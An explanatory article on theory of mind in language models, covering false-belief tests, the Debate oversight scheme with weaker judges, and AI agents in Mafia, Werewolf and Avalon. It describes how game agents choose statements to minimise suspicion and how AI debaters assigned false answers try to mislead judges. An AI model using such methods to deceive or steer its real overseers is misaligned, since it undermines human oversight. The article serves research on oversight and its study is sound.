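# Theory-of-mind tests in Debate and in social-deduction games such as Mafia

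## Theory of mind, Debate and Mafia

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute knowledge, beliefs and aims to others and to use this to predict or influence them. Psychologists have studied it in apes and children since the late 1970s. More recently, computer scientists have looked for it in large language models, some by making the models compete. In Debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge who knows less than they do. In social-deduction games such as Mafia, a minority of players with secret roles tries to keep the majority from finding them out. In both, one party has information that another lacks, and a player who keeps track of this difference ought to do better than one who ignores it.

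### False beliefs, and beliefs about beliefs

The best-known test of theory of mind is a short puppet play that Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith staged for children in 1985. Sally puts a marble in her basket and goes out. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to her own box. When Sally comes back, the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for her marble. Of the 27 typically developing children, 23 gave the right answer, the basket, but only 4 of the 20 autistic children did.

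Sally's belief has to be false for the test to work. If Anne had not moved the marble, a child could answer correctly by saying where it is, without considering what Sally believes.

Researchers grade such questions by how many people's beliefs the answer depends on. *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, a survey of the tests by Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2025), classes "Where will Sally look for her marble?" as a first-order question and "Where does Anne think Sally will look for her marble?" as a second-order one. Similarly, a first-order belief is about the facts, such as "Ann is the mafioso", and a second-order belief is about someone's belief, such as "Ben thinks I am the mafioso". Children begin to pass spoken first-order tests at about four and second-order ones one to three years later, according to *Five-Year-Olds' Systematic Errors in Second-Order False Belief Tasks*. Some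 tests for language models go up to the fourth order.

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) counts differently, by how deeply statements about knowledge are nested. It writes $K_a(\phi)$ for "agent a knows fact φ". A goal that depends on whether a knows that b knows φ, written $K_a(K_b(\phi))$, has depth two, although a attributes knowledge to only one other agent.

### Knowing what others think, and using it

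In the Sally-Anne test, the child only watches the characters. Researchers have built similar story tests for language models, and current models pass the classic forms. Chen and colleagues call these tests passive because the model observes the characters but never has to interact with them. This limitation seems minor for children, since anyone who can say where Sally will look can presumably also use that knowledge, for example to hide a marble from her.

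Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that nobody may presume this of a language model. They separate literal theory of mind, which is answering questions about another's mind or next move correctly, from functional theory of mind, which is adapting one's own conduct to that mind. They measure the first by how far predictions of the other player's moves differ from the actual moves. For the second they use regret, the reward a player missed by not playing the best response to this particular partner:

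$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(r_t^{*}-r_t\right)$$

Here $r_t^{*}$ is the reward in round t under the best response and $r_t$ is the reward the player got.

Riemer and colleagues' clearest example is Rock, Paper, Scissors against an opponent who makes the same move 100 times in a row. A win scores 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1, so a player who chooses at random averages about one point per round below the maximum. Llama 2 70B, an open model from 2023, predicted the opponent's move correctly 96.8% of the time but still averaged 0.97 points per round below the maximum. If it had played the winning move against each of its predictions, the gap would have been 0.05. Even when the researchers gave a later model, Llama 3 70B, the opponent's actual next move, it did worse than a simple program that learned the game from a table of past results.

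Those models are now outdated, and the opposite gap has since appeared. A small reasoning model derived from DeepSeek-R1 played almost perfectly against the one-move opponents but predicted only 64% of their moves. Against a tit-for-tat opponent in the same game, it did nearly as badly as a random player.

Juneja and colleagues looked for the same split in models of spring 2026. Their agents share a simulated house, see different rooms and can send only a few messages. The team first checked that agents could finish each task when everyone knew everything, so failures were unlikely to come from trouble with doors or furniture. On the harder half of the 300 tasks, none of seven models completed any task in all three attempts, though on average they answered 45% of the questions about their partners' knowledge correctly. The zero should be discounted somewhat, because the team generated these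 tasks mostly from examples that leading models had already failed. On the easier half, one Gemini model succeeded in 39% of attempts but answered only 27.5% of the questions about its partners' knowledge correctly. So models sometimes fail to use what they can state about their partners' knowledge, which the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the knowing-doing gap. They also sometimes succeed at a task without being able to state what their partners know.

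Debate and Mafia mainly test functional theory of mind, because a player has to use what it infers about the others.

### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed Debate as a way to oversee AI systems whose work people cannot check unaided. People can often judge what they could not have done themselves, such as a robot's backflip, but some answers have flaws too subtle for them to notice. Debate uses a second AI, as capable as the first and with a strong incentive, to find those flaws.

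In a round of Debate, two debaters see the same question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and the judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, and each debater is trained to win as often as it can. The judge might be told to choose the debater who made the most useful true statement. After training, the system can answer questions directly, without a debate.

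The paper's example is a question about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. At each step the judge learns something they would not have thought of, and the exchange continues until neither debater expects another statement to change the verdict. The debaters follow a single line of argument instead of listing all the merits of Alaska and Bali, and one who abandons that line ("no, Hawaii!") loses.

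Why would anyone let a weak judge rule on strong debaters? Irving and colleagues rest the proposal on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They compare the judge to a novice at a game of Go between two masters: the novice could not evaluate a single move but can count the score at the end. They also give a mathematical analogy. Let H be a judge who can check only things that take little computation. Alone, H can settle only easy questions, the class that computer scientists call P. If one adviser may supply a statement x for H to check, H can settle the questions in NP, whose answers may be hard to find but are easy to verify. With an opponent who may reply y, the test becomes

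$$\exists x\,\forall y\;\,H(q,x,y)$$

In words, the first debater has a statement x on question q that the judge accepts whatever the second debater replies. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for all". If the number of turns may grow with the size of the question, the same limited judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, a very large class that includes perfect play in games of limited length. This assumes that both debaters play perfectly and that the judge makes no mistake at the last step. "AI safety via debate" itself questions the second assumption, since people tend to accept arguments for what they already believe.

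Debate became a test of theory of mind through a practical compromise. In 2018 few AI systems could out-think a person, so "AI Safety via Debate" suggested giving the debaters information that the judge cannot see, with "knows more" standing in for "thinks better". In the paper's small experiment, the debaters saw a handwritten digit and the judge, an image classifier, saw only the few pixels they chose to reveal. The judge was much more accurate with these pixels than with random ones. Many models now out-think most people on many questions, but hiding information is still useful because an experimenter who hides a text from the judge knows exactly what the judge is missing and can check whether the debaters allowed for it.

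In the original proposal, the debaters choose their own answers and may agree. Experimenters usually assign them opposing answers, so one debater has to defend a false one. To find out what the opponent contributes, they also run consultancy, in which a single AI consultant argues for one answer, right or wrong, to the same kind of judge. The consultant has the same information as a debater but no opponent to contradict it.

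### Mafia and its relatives

Dmitry Davidoff, a psychology student at Moscow State University, devised Mafia in 1986. *A Theoretical Study of Mafia Games* (2008) describes it as a game between an informed minority and an uninformed majority. A moderator deals the roles in secret. The mafiosi learn who their partners are, but the villagers learn only their own role and the number of mafiosi.

Play alternates between night and day. At night everyone closes their eyes except the mafiosi, who silently agree on a victim. In the morning the moderator announces the death, and the survivors, mafiosi included, discuss whom to blame and vote one player out. The villagers win when no mafiosi are left. The mafia wins when it equals the villagers in number, because they can then no longer outvote it. With two mafiosi among seven players, a single wrong vote on the first day lets the mafia win the following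 night. Many groups add a detective, who learns one player's allegiance each night, and a doctor, who can protect someone.

Braverman, Etesami and Mossel (2008) proved that in *Mafia* without a detective, ideal citizens gain nothing from discussion and can do no better than vote out players at random. To do this, all players name a number at the same time, and the remainder after dividing the sum by the number of players determines who is eliminated. One honest citizen is enough to make the choice random. No other strategy does better, because ideal mafiosi would behave exactly like citizens until they had a majority. Under such play, the mafia's chances are comparable to the citizens' when its size is on the order of the square root of the number of players. In simulations, 50 mafiosi among 10,000 players won almost half the time. With one detective, the mafia needs a fixed share of all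 players to have comparable chances.

Real players in the mafia role make mistakes, such as contradicting themselves or defending a partner a little too warmly. Such mistakes are the only evidence the villagers have about who is mafia.

The other games that researchers use vary this scheme:

- Werewolf is Mafia with werewolves for mafiosi and, as a rule, a seer for the detective.
- In Avalon nobody dies: the players vote on who goes on a series of quests, which members of the evil team can secretly sabotage, and a good player called Merlin knows who is evil but loses the game for the good side if the evil team identifies him at the end.
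- Among Us is a video game in which the crew of a spaceship do chores while impostors kill them out of sight, so that players argue over where each of them was and what they saw.
- In Blood on the Clocktower every player has a special character, some receive false information without knowing it, and the dead go on talking and keep one last vote.

| Game | Who knows more | What they know | What the others have to go on |
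|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Both debaters | The evidence, such as a full text | The debaters' statements and whatever evidence they reveal |
| Mafia | Mafiosi | Who the mafiosi are | Deaths, talk and votes |
| Werewolf | Werewolves; in part the seer | Who the werewolves are; for the seer, one player's allegiance per night | Deaths, talk and votes |
| Avalon | Evil team and Merlin | Who is evil | Talk, votes on teams, results of quests |
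| Among Us | Impostors | Who the impostors are and what they did unseen | What each player saw nearby, talk in meetings |
| Blood on the Clocktower | Evil team | Who is on the evil team | Private clues, some of them false, and talk |

In every row, the better-informed side has to consider the second and third columns from the other side's point of view. A debater who says that the letter settles the matter won't persuade a judge who doesn't know the letter exists. A mafioso has to consider suspicion, the probability each other player assigns to his being in the mafia. A defence that would calm a trusting villager may confirm the fears of a wary one.

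The judge in a debate, however, has no role to hide and nothing to gain from misleading anyone, so apart from the opponent, a debater mainly has to consider what one disinterested listener knows and believes. In Mafia, the players judge one another. A player who accuses another gives everyone, including the accused, a reason to wonder about the accuser, so second-order beliefs come up at almost every turn.

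### Has the model modelled another mind?

A model with theory of mind would be expected to score well in either game, but a good score could also have several other explanations. Wang and Liu (2025) point out in *Observer, Not Player* that a win rate combines the effects of pattern recognition, planning, opponent modelling and luck. In the 2018 digit experiment, the debaters were a search program that tried about ten thousand continuations before every move, used the judge itself to score them, and kept what worked. They persuaded the judge very well without needing any idea of what it believed.

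This would not trouble Riemer and colleagues, who define functional theory of mind by what a player achieves and say outright that it does not require an explicit model of anyone's mind. A player may do just as well by tracking an outward sign that always accompanies what the other player is thinking. That may be enough for someone who wants a useful assistant, but it leaves open whether the model would cope if a new partner or changed rules meant that the sign no longer matched the thought. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) also finds reason to doubt the usual assumption that tests valid for humans can show whether a language model has a theory of mind.

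Psychologists had a similar difficulty with the Sally-Anne test, which some children may have failed because the story was hard to follow rather than because they had trouble understanding other minds. The Transmitter's *1985 paper on the theory of mind* describes the control that Debbie Zaitchik introduced in 1990. Sally takes a Polaroid photograph of the ball in the basket, Anne moves the ball to a box, and the child has to say where the ball will be in the picture. The photograph is out of date, as Sally's belief is, but the question doesn't involve anyone's beliefs. A child who fails both tasks may find such stories hard, while one who fails only the belief task seems to have trouble with minds in particular. The nearest equivalent in Debate or Mafia is to keep the evidence, the rules and the opponent fixed, change only what a listener knows, and see whether the model changes what it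 tells that listener.

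## How a player can work out hidden roles and other players' suspicions

Probability theory provides a standard for judging whether a model tailors what it says to what its listeners know. It determines how suspicious a perfectly consistent player would be after each new piece of evidence, and therefore which statement would serve a speaker best.

### Updating a suspicion

Take a game of Mafia with one mafioso. Let $s(k)$ be a villager's suspicion of player k, and let $P(m\mid k)$ be the probability of hearing statement m if k is the mafioso. Bayes' rule then gives the villager's suspicion of k after the statement:

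$$s(k\mid m)=\frac{s(k)\,P(m\mid k)}{\sum_{i}s(i)\,P(m\mid i)}$$

The villager multiplies each old suspicion by how probable the statement would be if that suspicion were correct, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose Ann, Ben, Cora, Dan and Fay are playing, and one of them is the mafioso. Fay is a villager with no other information, so she gives each of the other four a 0.25 probability of being the mafioso. Ann then accuses Ben. Assume she would do this with probability 0.6 if she is the mafioso, 0.5 if Ben is, and 0.3 if Cora or Dan is. The probability is higher for Ben than for Cora or Dan because a guilty Ben may have given himself away.

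| If the mafioso is | Suspicion before | Probability that Ann accuses Ben | Product | Suspicion after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.150 | 0.35 |
| Ben | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.29 |
| Cora | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.075 | 0.18 |
| Dan | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.075 | 0.18 |

The accusation makes Fay more suspicious of Ben, but even more suspicious of Ann, though this depends on the assumed rates. Ann accuses Ben 37% of the time, averaged over the three cases in which she is a villager. Suspicion of her rises if a mafioso would accuse him more often than that, and falls if less often. *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that accusations in Werewolf made 40 open-weight models more suspicious of the accused on average but less suspicious of the accuser. That would be reasonable if werewolves rarely accused anyone.

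Suppose that Fay is the detective and learned last night that Ben is innocent. Before Ann speaks, Fay assigns Ann, Cora and Dan a one-third probability of guilt each. Ann's accusation of Ben raises Fay's suspicion of her to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.3 + 0.3) = 0.5. This is an increase of 0.17, compared with 0.10 if Fay didn't know Ben was innocent, because she can rule out the possibility that Ann noticed something about a guilty Ben. Ben also knows that the accusation is false, but he can't rule out Fay as a suspect, so his suspicion of Ann rises from 0.25 to 0.4.

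With more than one mafioso, the player has to compare whole teams, because one player's guilt affects the probability of another's. *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example from Avalon. Two of five players are evil. A quest by Alice and Bob fails, and so does one by Carol and Dave. Each failed quest had at least one evil member, which accounts for both evil players, so Eve must be good. Four of the ten possible pairs remain, and each of the other four players is evil with probability 0.5. The smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, did not work out that Eve was good, although larger models did. A player can solve this puzzle without considering what Eve or anyone else believes.

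### Choosing what to say

A speaker has to run the calculation from the other side. If Ann is the mafioso and wants to attract as little suspicion as possible, she estimates for each possible statement how every listener j would update, adds up the resulting suspicions of herself, and picks the statement with the lowest total:

$$m^{*}=\arg\min_{m}\sum_{j\neq \text{Ann}} s_j(\text{Ann}\mid m)$$

This requires second-order beliefs, since $s_j(\text{Ann}\mid m)$ is Ann's estimate of what j will believe about her. She must also estimate what each listener already knows. If she thinks there is a 50% chance that Fay has checked Ben, she should expect Fay's suspicion to be about 0.43 after the accusation, halfway between the two results above.

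Suppose Ann's only alternative is to keep quiet. On the assumed rates, a mafioso keeps quiet with probability 0.4, and a villager with probability 0.7 if Ben is innocent and 0.5 if he is guilty. If she keeps quiet, an uninformed Fay's suspicion of her falls to 0.17. A mafioso who wants to avoid suspicion should therefore say nothing. A villager in Ann's position might speak up anyway, because she also wants the group to vote out the right person.

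*The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (2025) applies the same reasoning to a word game in which Alice gives hints that her partner Bob should understand and her opponent Eve should not. Listeners update by Bayes' rule, and the paper derives that Bob has the best chance of guessing correctly only if he models what Alice believes about Eve's beliefs. So even a listener may need second-order beliefs if the speaker chose her words with a third person in mind.

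*MultiMind* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that chooses what to say by predicting how it will affect the other players' suspicions. It plays One Night Ultimate Werewolf, which has a single night and a single vote. A language model first reduces everything the players say to simple statements such as "player 2 suspects player 4". A small neural network then estimates how strongly each player suspects every other. Before speaking, the program searches through combinations of up to three such statements, a facial expression and a tone of voice, and picks the one the network predicts will draw the least suspicion to itself. The language model turns that combination into ordinary speech.

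In 400 games with players drawn at random from five types of agent, MultiMind won 49.8% of the time and the other agents won between 38% and 42%. As a werewolf, it received 1.05 votes per game, compared with 1.20 to 1.44 for the others. Its lead almost disappeared when one of eight human volunteers joined each game, with MultiMind winning 42.2% of the time and the next-best agent 40.6%.

The network learned to predict suspicions from 5,000 games among language models, which had to name their suspects after every speech. It has 25 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the number in a modern language model. With the same amount of search, the player won 51% of its games using this network and 53% when Gemini 2.0 Flash filled in the table instead, but planning with Gemini took over ten minutes rather than about four seconds. With more search, the player using the small network won 66% of its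 games, so a modest statistical model can make second-order predictions that are good enough to win.

A speaker can also influence other players without estimating their suspicions. In *The Stackelberg Speaker*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained a model to rephrase a player's statements so that the next player would be more likely to give one of three desired replies and less likely to give one of three undesired ones. Adding the model to the best existing Werewolf agent raised that agent's win rate from 38.6% to 44.7%, and the best Avalon agent gained about four points. The reward measured only the probability of the listener's words, so the model did not have to learn anything about beliefs, though it may have done so.

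### The same act from a fixed rule

In the example, a mafioso who goes through the whole calculation keeps quiet, and so does one who follows the rule "a mafioso stays quiet" without considering what anyone else thinks. An observer who sees only Ann's silence can't tell which kind of mafioso she is.

The calculation and the rule lead to different choices when the other players' expectations change. Suppose the group has played together for months and everyone knows that mafiosi never accuse. Ann's silence now raises Fay's suspicion of her to 0.34, while an accusation would clear her completely. The calculation therefore favors accusing Ben, but the rule is still to keep quiet. Once mafiosi start to accuse, the listeners should revise their rates again. These revisions stop when a mafioso accuses Ben 37% of the time, as often as a villager does on average, because Fay's suspicion of Ann then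 stays at 0.25 whatever Ann does. This is a small case of the result by Braverman and colleagues, in which ideal mafiosi behave exactly like citizens.

In *AVCORP*, Saad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wanted 250 Avalon games for training models to detect deception, and they used a program to decide who went on each quest. The program kept a tally for every player, adding 1 when the player took part in a failed quest and subtracting 0.3 after a successful one. An evil leader left out anyone whose tally was more than 1 above the group's average, to preserve cover. The program only compared two numbers, and the tally didn't depend on what any particular player knew. Even so, someone reading the game record could easily conclude that the leader had thought about how the choice would look to the others.

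### Inference outside the language model

If finding hidden roles is largely calculation, a program might do it better than a language model. Two research groups tested this in 2025 by having the model handle the language while separate software calculated the probabilities.

GRAIL, a system by Rahimirad and colleagues, plays for the good side in a simplified six-player Avalon with two evil players and no special roles. It represents the game as a factor graph, a network of variables connected by functions that determine which combinations are possible or probable. The variables are each player's role and, for every quest, the team, the votes and the result. One function ensures that exactly two players are evil. The others come from a small neural network that estimates how likely a player is to be evil, given the teams, votes and results so far. The network learned this from the records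 of more than 100,000 games, without the conversation. An algorithm called belief propagation then passes numbers back and forth along the graph to find the roles that best fit the teams, votes and results.

The language model reads the chat and judges whether each player now seems more suspicious, less suspicious or the same. Its answer shifts the starting probability for that player by a fixed amount, which is small in the early rounds and larger later on. The language model also writes GRAIL's messages, but it doesn't decide the votes. GRAIL follows a fixed rule and approves a team only if every member is more likely good than evil.

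Teams of four GRAIL players won 75% of their games, averaged over four kinds of evil opponent. DeepSeek-R1, playing without a graph, won 71%, and OpenAI's o4-mini won 40%. With 20 games per pairing, the difference between GRAIL and DeepSeek-R1 could easily be chance, but GRAIL wrote less than a tenth as much text. The comparison with ReCon is more informative because both methods used the same model, GPT-4.1. ReCon, which prompts the model to consider the game from its opponents' perspective as well as its own, won 43%.

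The researchers also tested each half of the system alone. The good side still won 75% of its games when the system used only the graph to decide whom to trust and a small model of 8 billion parameters to write the messages. Performance fell sharply with smaller models when the system used only the language model's judgements of the chat.

Three GRAIL players and one human on the good side played against two evil humans, and none of the humans knew that AI agents were playing. The good side won 10 of 15 games with GRAIL and 4 of 15 when o4-mini took GRAIL's place. The difference is large, but with so few games it falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.054). GRAIL separated good players from evil ones less confidently against humans than against other AI agents, and information from the conversation helped it more.

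*CSP4SDG*, by Xu, Meng and colleagues, goes further and uses no training. A language model translates the record of a game into hard and soft constraints. Hard constraints come from the rules, for example that a quest with one sabotage card had at least one evil member. The program lists every assignment of roles and deletes those that break a hard constraint. Soft constraints come from what players say and how they vote, and each adds to the score of the assignments that agree with it. The extended version of *CSP4SDG* (2025) gives a set of fixed weights for Mafia. The statement "X is mafia" counts 0.5 towards X's guilt and a vote against X counts 0.2, whoever is speaking or voting. An alternative version weights each statement by how much it would narrow down the possibilities. Dividing each assignment's score by the total gives its probability.

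The researchers tried this on records of 21 Avalon games and 44 Mafia games played by people. The table shows the average probability given to each player's true role in games where no good player lied about their own role. The solver uses the second weighting, and the language model is GPT-4o-mini.

| Game and point of view | Random guess | Model alone | Solver alone | Model given the solver's answer |
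|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avalon, public information only | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| Avalon, ordinary good player | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| Mafia, public information only | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Mafia, mafioso | 1.00 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.89 |

The model alone did worse than random guessing in all four rows, and in Avalon larger models such as GPT-4.1 did hardly better. Beating it is therefore weak evidence that the solver works well, and on Mafia's public information the solver was only five points better than chance. The last row is for a mafioso, who already knows everyone's role, so the model only had to repeat what it had been told. It still gave the true roles an average of only 0.59, which looks more like trouble keeping facts straight than trouble understanding people.

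Xu and colleagues concluded that language models have a conceptual limitation here that larger models won't overcome. They used models from 2024 and early 2025, and later results count against such a general claim. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) reports that several families of models became better at identifying evil players and werewolves when researchers rewarded them for it, with no solver attached. Size alone still doesn't determine how well a model does this, though. In late 2026, Saad and colleagues' best trained detector, which had 8 billion parameters, identified evil players better than GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro and as well as Claude Opus 5.5. Its training games and the test games came from the same program, which gave it an advantage because it could learn that program's patterns.

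### What role inference requires

GRAIL estimates who is evil, but its graph doesn't represent what any player knows or suspects. Rahimirad and colleagues therefore use the term loosely when they describe it as having first-order theory of mind. GRAIL still won far more often than ReCon, which prompts the same language model to take other players' perspectives. At least in this version of Avalon, keeping careful track of the evidence seems to matter more for finding evil players than reasoning about their minds.

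The inference needs facts about how people with secrets behave, but it works the same way wherever those facts come from. They can come from reasoning about minds. To arrive at Fay's figure of 0.6 for an accusation by a mafioso, a person who had never seen a game would have to imagine what they would do in the mafioso's place. But Xu and colleagues chose their fixed weights by hand and tuned them, and GRAIL's network learned its probabilities from old games. The source matters when habits change, as in the group whose mafiosi never accuse. A player relying on old frequencies will then make mistakes until it has seen enough new games, whereas one who understands what mafiosi want might foresee the change.

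Such software can also change a game in ways other than keeping a better record of suspicions. In *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave the players in nine-player Werewolf a running estimate of everyone's role. After each event, the program raised or lowered the estimate depending on the type of event and how credible the source seemed. The villagers' side won 39% of 200 games with these estimates, against 20.5% without them. The villagers won 25.3% of games when only they had the estimates, and 31.3% when only the werewolves had them. Giving the estimates to the villagers alone should have helped them most if they had won more by getting better at finding werewolves. With 150 games in each condition, this difference may be chance. But the players also chose the program's top suspect only about a fifth of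 the time, and Gao and colleagues leave open why the villagers did better. GRAIL avoids this uncertainty because its estimates determine its votes directly.

All this work concerns the side that has to find out the hidden roles. GRAIL never plays an evil role, and Rahimirad and colleagues say that deceiving others would require second-order beliefs, which they leave to later work. MultiMind predicts what others suspect, but its network learned from what players had said about their suspicions. MultiMind would need more information to handle two listeners who have heard the same conversation but know different things, such as Fay the villager and Fay the detective. Identifying the mafioso is therefore weaker evidence of theory of mind than speaking differently to these two listeners.

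## Debate before a judge who has not seen the evidence

Experimenters usually create an information gap in Debate by hiding a fictional story from the judge. Two debaters read the story, which is about 5,000 words long. The judge sees only a question about it, two possible answers, the debaters' speeches and the passages they quote.

### How a debate runs

Most of these experiments use QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about long texts, many of them old science-fiction stories. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used only questions that all readers with unlimited time had answered correctly and most readers given 45 seconds with the story had got wrong. Each debate set the right answer against the wrong answer that careful readers had found most tempting. General knowledge is little help with invented stories, and in 91% of the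 debates the judge started within five percentage points of 50:50.

The judge can't check whether a debater has made up a quotation, so software compares each quotation with the story and marks it as verified if the words match. A verified quotation can still mislead, because the debater chooses where it starts and stops.

A debate in this experiment went as follows:

1. The judge read the question and the two answers and gave a probability for each.
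2. Both debaters wrote an opening speech without seeing the other's. A speech had up to 750 characters, of which 250 could be quotation, so a round revealed at most 1.8% of an average story.
3. The judge received both speeches at the same moment. Debaters with a false answer to defend often took longer to write, and the delay would have given them away.
4. The judge wrote a reply, often with questions, and gave new probabilities. The debaters saw all of this.
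5. The judge either ended the debate or asked for another round, in which the debaters spoke one after the other.

The judge's score was

$$S=\log_2 p-0.05\,t$$

where p is the probability that the judge finally gave to the right answer and t is the number of times the judge asked to continue. A judge who stopped at once with 50% scored −1. One who continued twice and ended at 80% on the right answer scored −0.42. A debater's score was the logarithm of the probability that the judge finally gave to that debater's answer, so it depended only on what the judge ended up believing.

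Later experiments simplified the procedure. Their debates usually last three rounds, both debaters speak at the same time in each round, and the judge reads the transcript without taking part.

### A passage the judge has never read

Suppose the story is about Oru, the captain of a small freighter, and the question is why she turns her ship round. The right answer is that she wants to rescue her brother Tam, and the wrong answer is that her reactor is failing. The sentence "Two short notes and a long one came over the radio, and Oru swung the ship round" appears near the end of the story.

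The debater with the right answer quotes this sentence and adds that the whistle settles the matter. The quotation is genuine, and anyone who had read the story would agree that the whistle settles it. But the judge doesn't know who is whistling, and three notes over a radio sound like an alarm. The opponent only has to quote a line about the reactor running hot to make the honest debater's best evidence count for the other side.

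To repair the argument, the debater first quotes a sentence from the opening pages: "When they were children, Tam used to call her home with two short notes and a long one." The debater then quotes the radio passage, and might also point out that the reactor had been hot for hours before Oru turned.

The first speech was as true as the second, but it failed because the debater assumed the judge knew something that only the two debaters had read.

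### Results from 2022 to 2024

The models in these experiments are long out of date, and the earliest experiments used no models at all. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 writers to argue for right and wrong answers to questions about a story. Each argument could be up to 500 characters long, with one to three short passages from the story as support. The writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer. The 194 judges could look at the whole story, but only for 90 seconds. With the story alone, they were right 62–70% of the time, depending on how the researchers had chosen the wrong answer. The selected passages raised this to 72–74%, but adding the arguments did not raise it further. In a survey afterwards, nearly a quarter of the judges said they mistrusted the arguments.

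The two arguments may have failed because neither replied to the other. Later that year, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues added a written rebuttal to each argument and gave the judges up to five minutes (*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, 2022). Judges were slightly less accurate with the arguments and rebuttals than without them, though the difference was not significant.

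Michael and colleagues gave the judge no direct access to the story and recruited more skilled debaters. Of their 19 participants, who served as both debaters and judges, 12 came from New York University's debate team. Judges reached the correct verdict more often with human debate than with human consultancy, although the debaters revealed only 3.5% of the story on average. The comparison is imperfect because the team introduced consultancy four months after the debates began, and the group of debaters changed over that time.

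When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, debate had no advantage over consultancy. GPT-4 was worse than the humans at deceiving judges, who rejected the wrong answer in 87% of the consultancies in which GPT-4 defended it, but in only 60% of those in which a human did.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues had more success with AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). They used GPT-4-Turbo, chose the most persuasive of 16 drafts for each speech, and had both people and language models judge the debates. Both kinds of judge did much better with a debate than with a consultancy or no help. A language model that could read the whole story was right 92.5% of the time, so debate closed more than half of the gap between judging without help and reading the story.

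| Experiment | Debaters | Judges | No arguments | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | People | People, 90 seconds with the story | 72–74% | Not tested | 68–72% |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | People | People, 5 minutes with the story | 75% | Not tested | 72% |
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | Not tested | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | Not tested | 80% | 78% |
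| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

In the two rows for Parrish and colleagues, the judges without arguments still had the selected passages, so their starting point was much higher than that of Khan and colleagues' judges.

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) asked whether debate also helps when nothing is hidden from the judge. They hid a text from the judge in three of their nine tasks: a QuALITY story, an encyclopedia article, or an expert's explanation of a hard science question. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic and questions about images, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Gemini 1.5 Pro debated, and four models of different strengths judged.

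Debate beat consultancy on every type of task. When the text was hidden from the judge, debate also beat having the judge answer alone, except with the weakest judge, Gemma 7B. Judges who could read the text still did best. On text-only tasks where nothing was hidden, GPT-3.5 did somewhat better after a debate than alone (p = 0.037), and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference. Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse after a debate than alone. Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging copies of itself, so the debaters had no advantage over it in knowledge or ability.

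### Why hiding the story makes a difference

Michael and colleagues give three reasons why they found a benefit and Parrish and colleagues did not.

- **Length.** The earlier writers faced at most one rebuttal, so they never had to defend themselves for long. In an open-ended debate the opponent may always get another turn, which makes lying riskier.
- **The judge's ignorance.** A judge who can skim the story may find the answer there and pay little attention to the arguments. A judge who can't see it has to use what the debaters provide.
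- **Interaction.** A judge who can ask questions can steer the debaters towards whatever is still unclear.

Their own data give some support to the argument from length, since a quarter of the wrong verdicts in human debates came from judges who had stopped after one round. But later experiments mostly favor the judge's ignorance as the explanation. When Khan and colleagues let human judges question the debaters between rounds, the judges' accuracy didn't change. More rounds didn't help their model judges either, and Kenton and colleagues found no significant effect from cutting debates from three rounds to one. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) likewise reports equal accuracy for debates of one and two turns.

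All these debates had a fixed length, so they don't test whether the threat of another rebuttal keeps debaters honest. But Khan and colleagues' human judges reached 88% accuracy without that threat.

If the judge's ignorance of the evidence is what matters, debate may help largely because debaters supply that evidence. Khan and colleagues tried debates with quotations only, arguments only, and both. Their model judge did best with quotations only and worst with arguments only, because a debater defending a false answer can mislead the judge more easily with free argument than with passages from the story. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues similarly found that the selected passages helped people but the arguments did not.

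### When the judge says what they believe

In Michael and colleagues' debates, the debaters could read the judge's current probabilities and comments after every round. Suppose the judge in the example about Captain Oru writes, "70% for the reactor. I take the whistle to be some kind of alarm." The honest debater can easily see from this comment that the judge is missing the childhood scene. The debater must still find the right passage, but no longer has to infer what the judge believes.

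This is useful for oversight, where the aim is to get the judge to the right answer. But it makes the task easier as a test of theory of mind, because a debater who responds well to such a report might not have known about the judge's misunderstanding without it. Khan and colleagues' standard debates are a harder test because the judge is silent, so the debaters have to guess what a reader will find unclear and never learn whether they guessed correctly.

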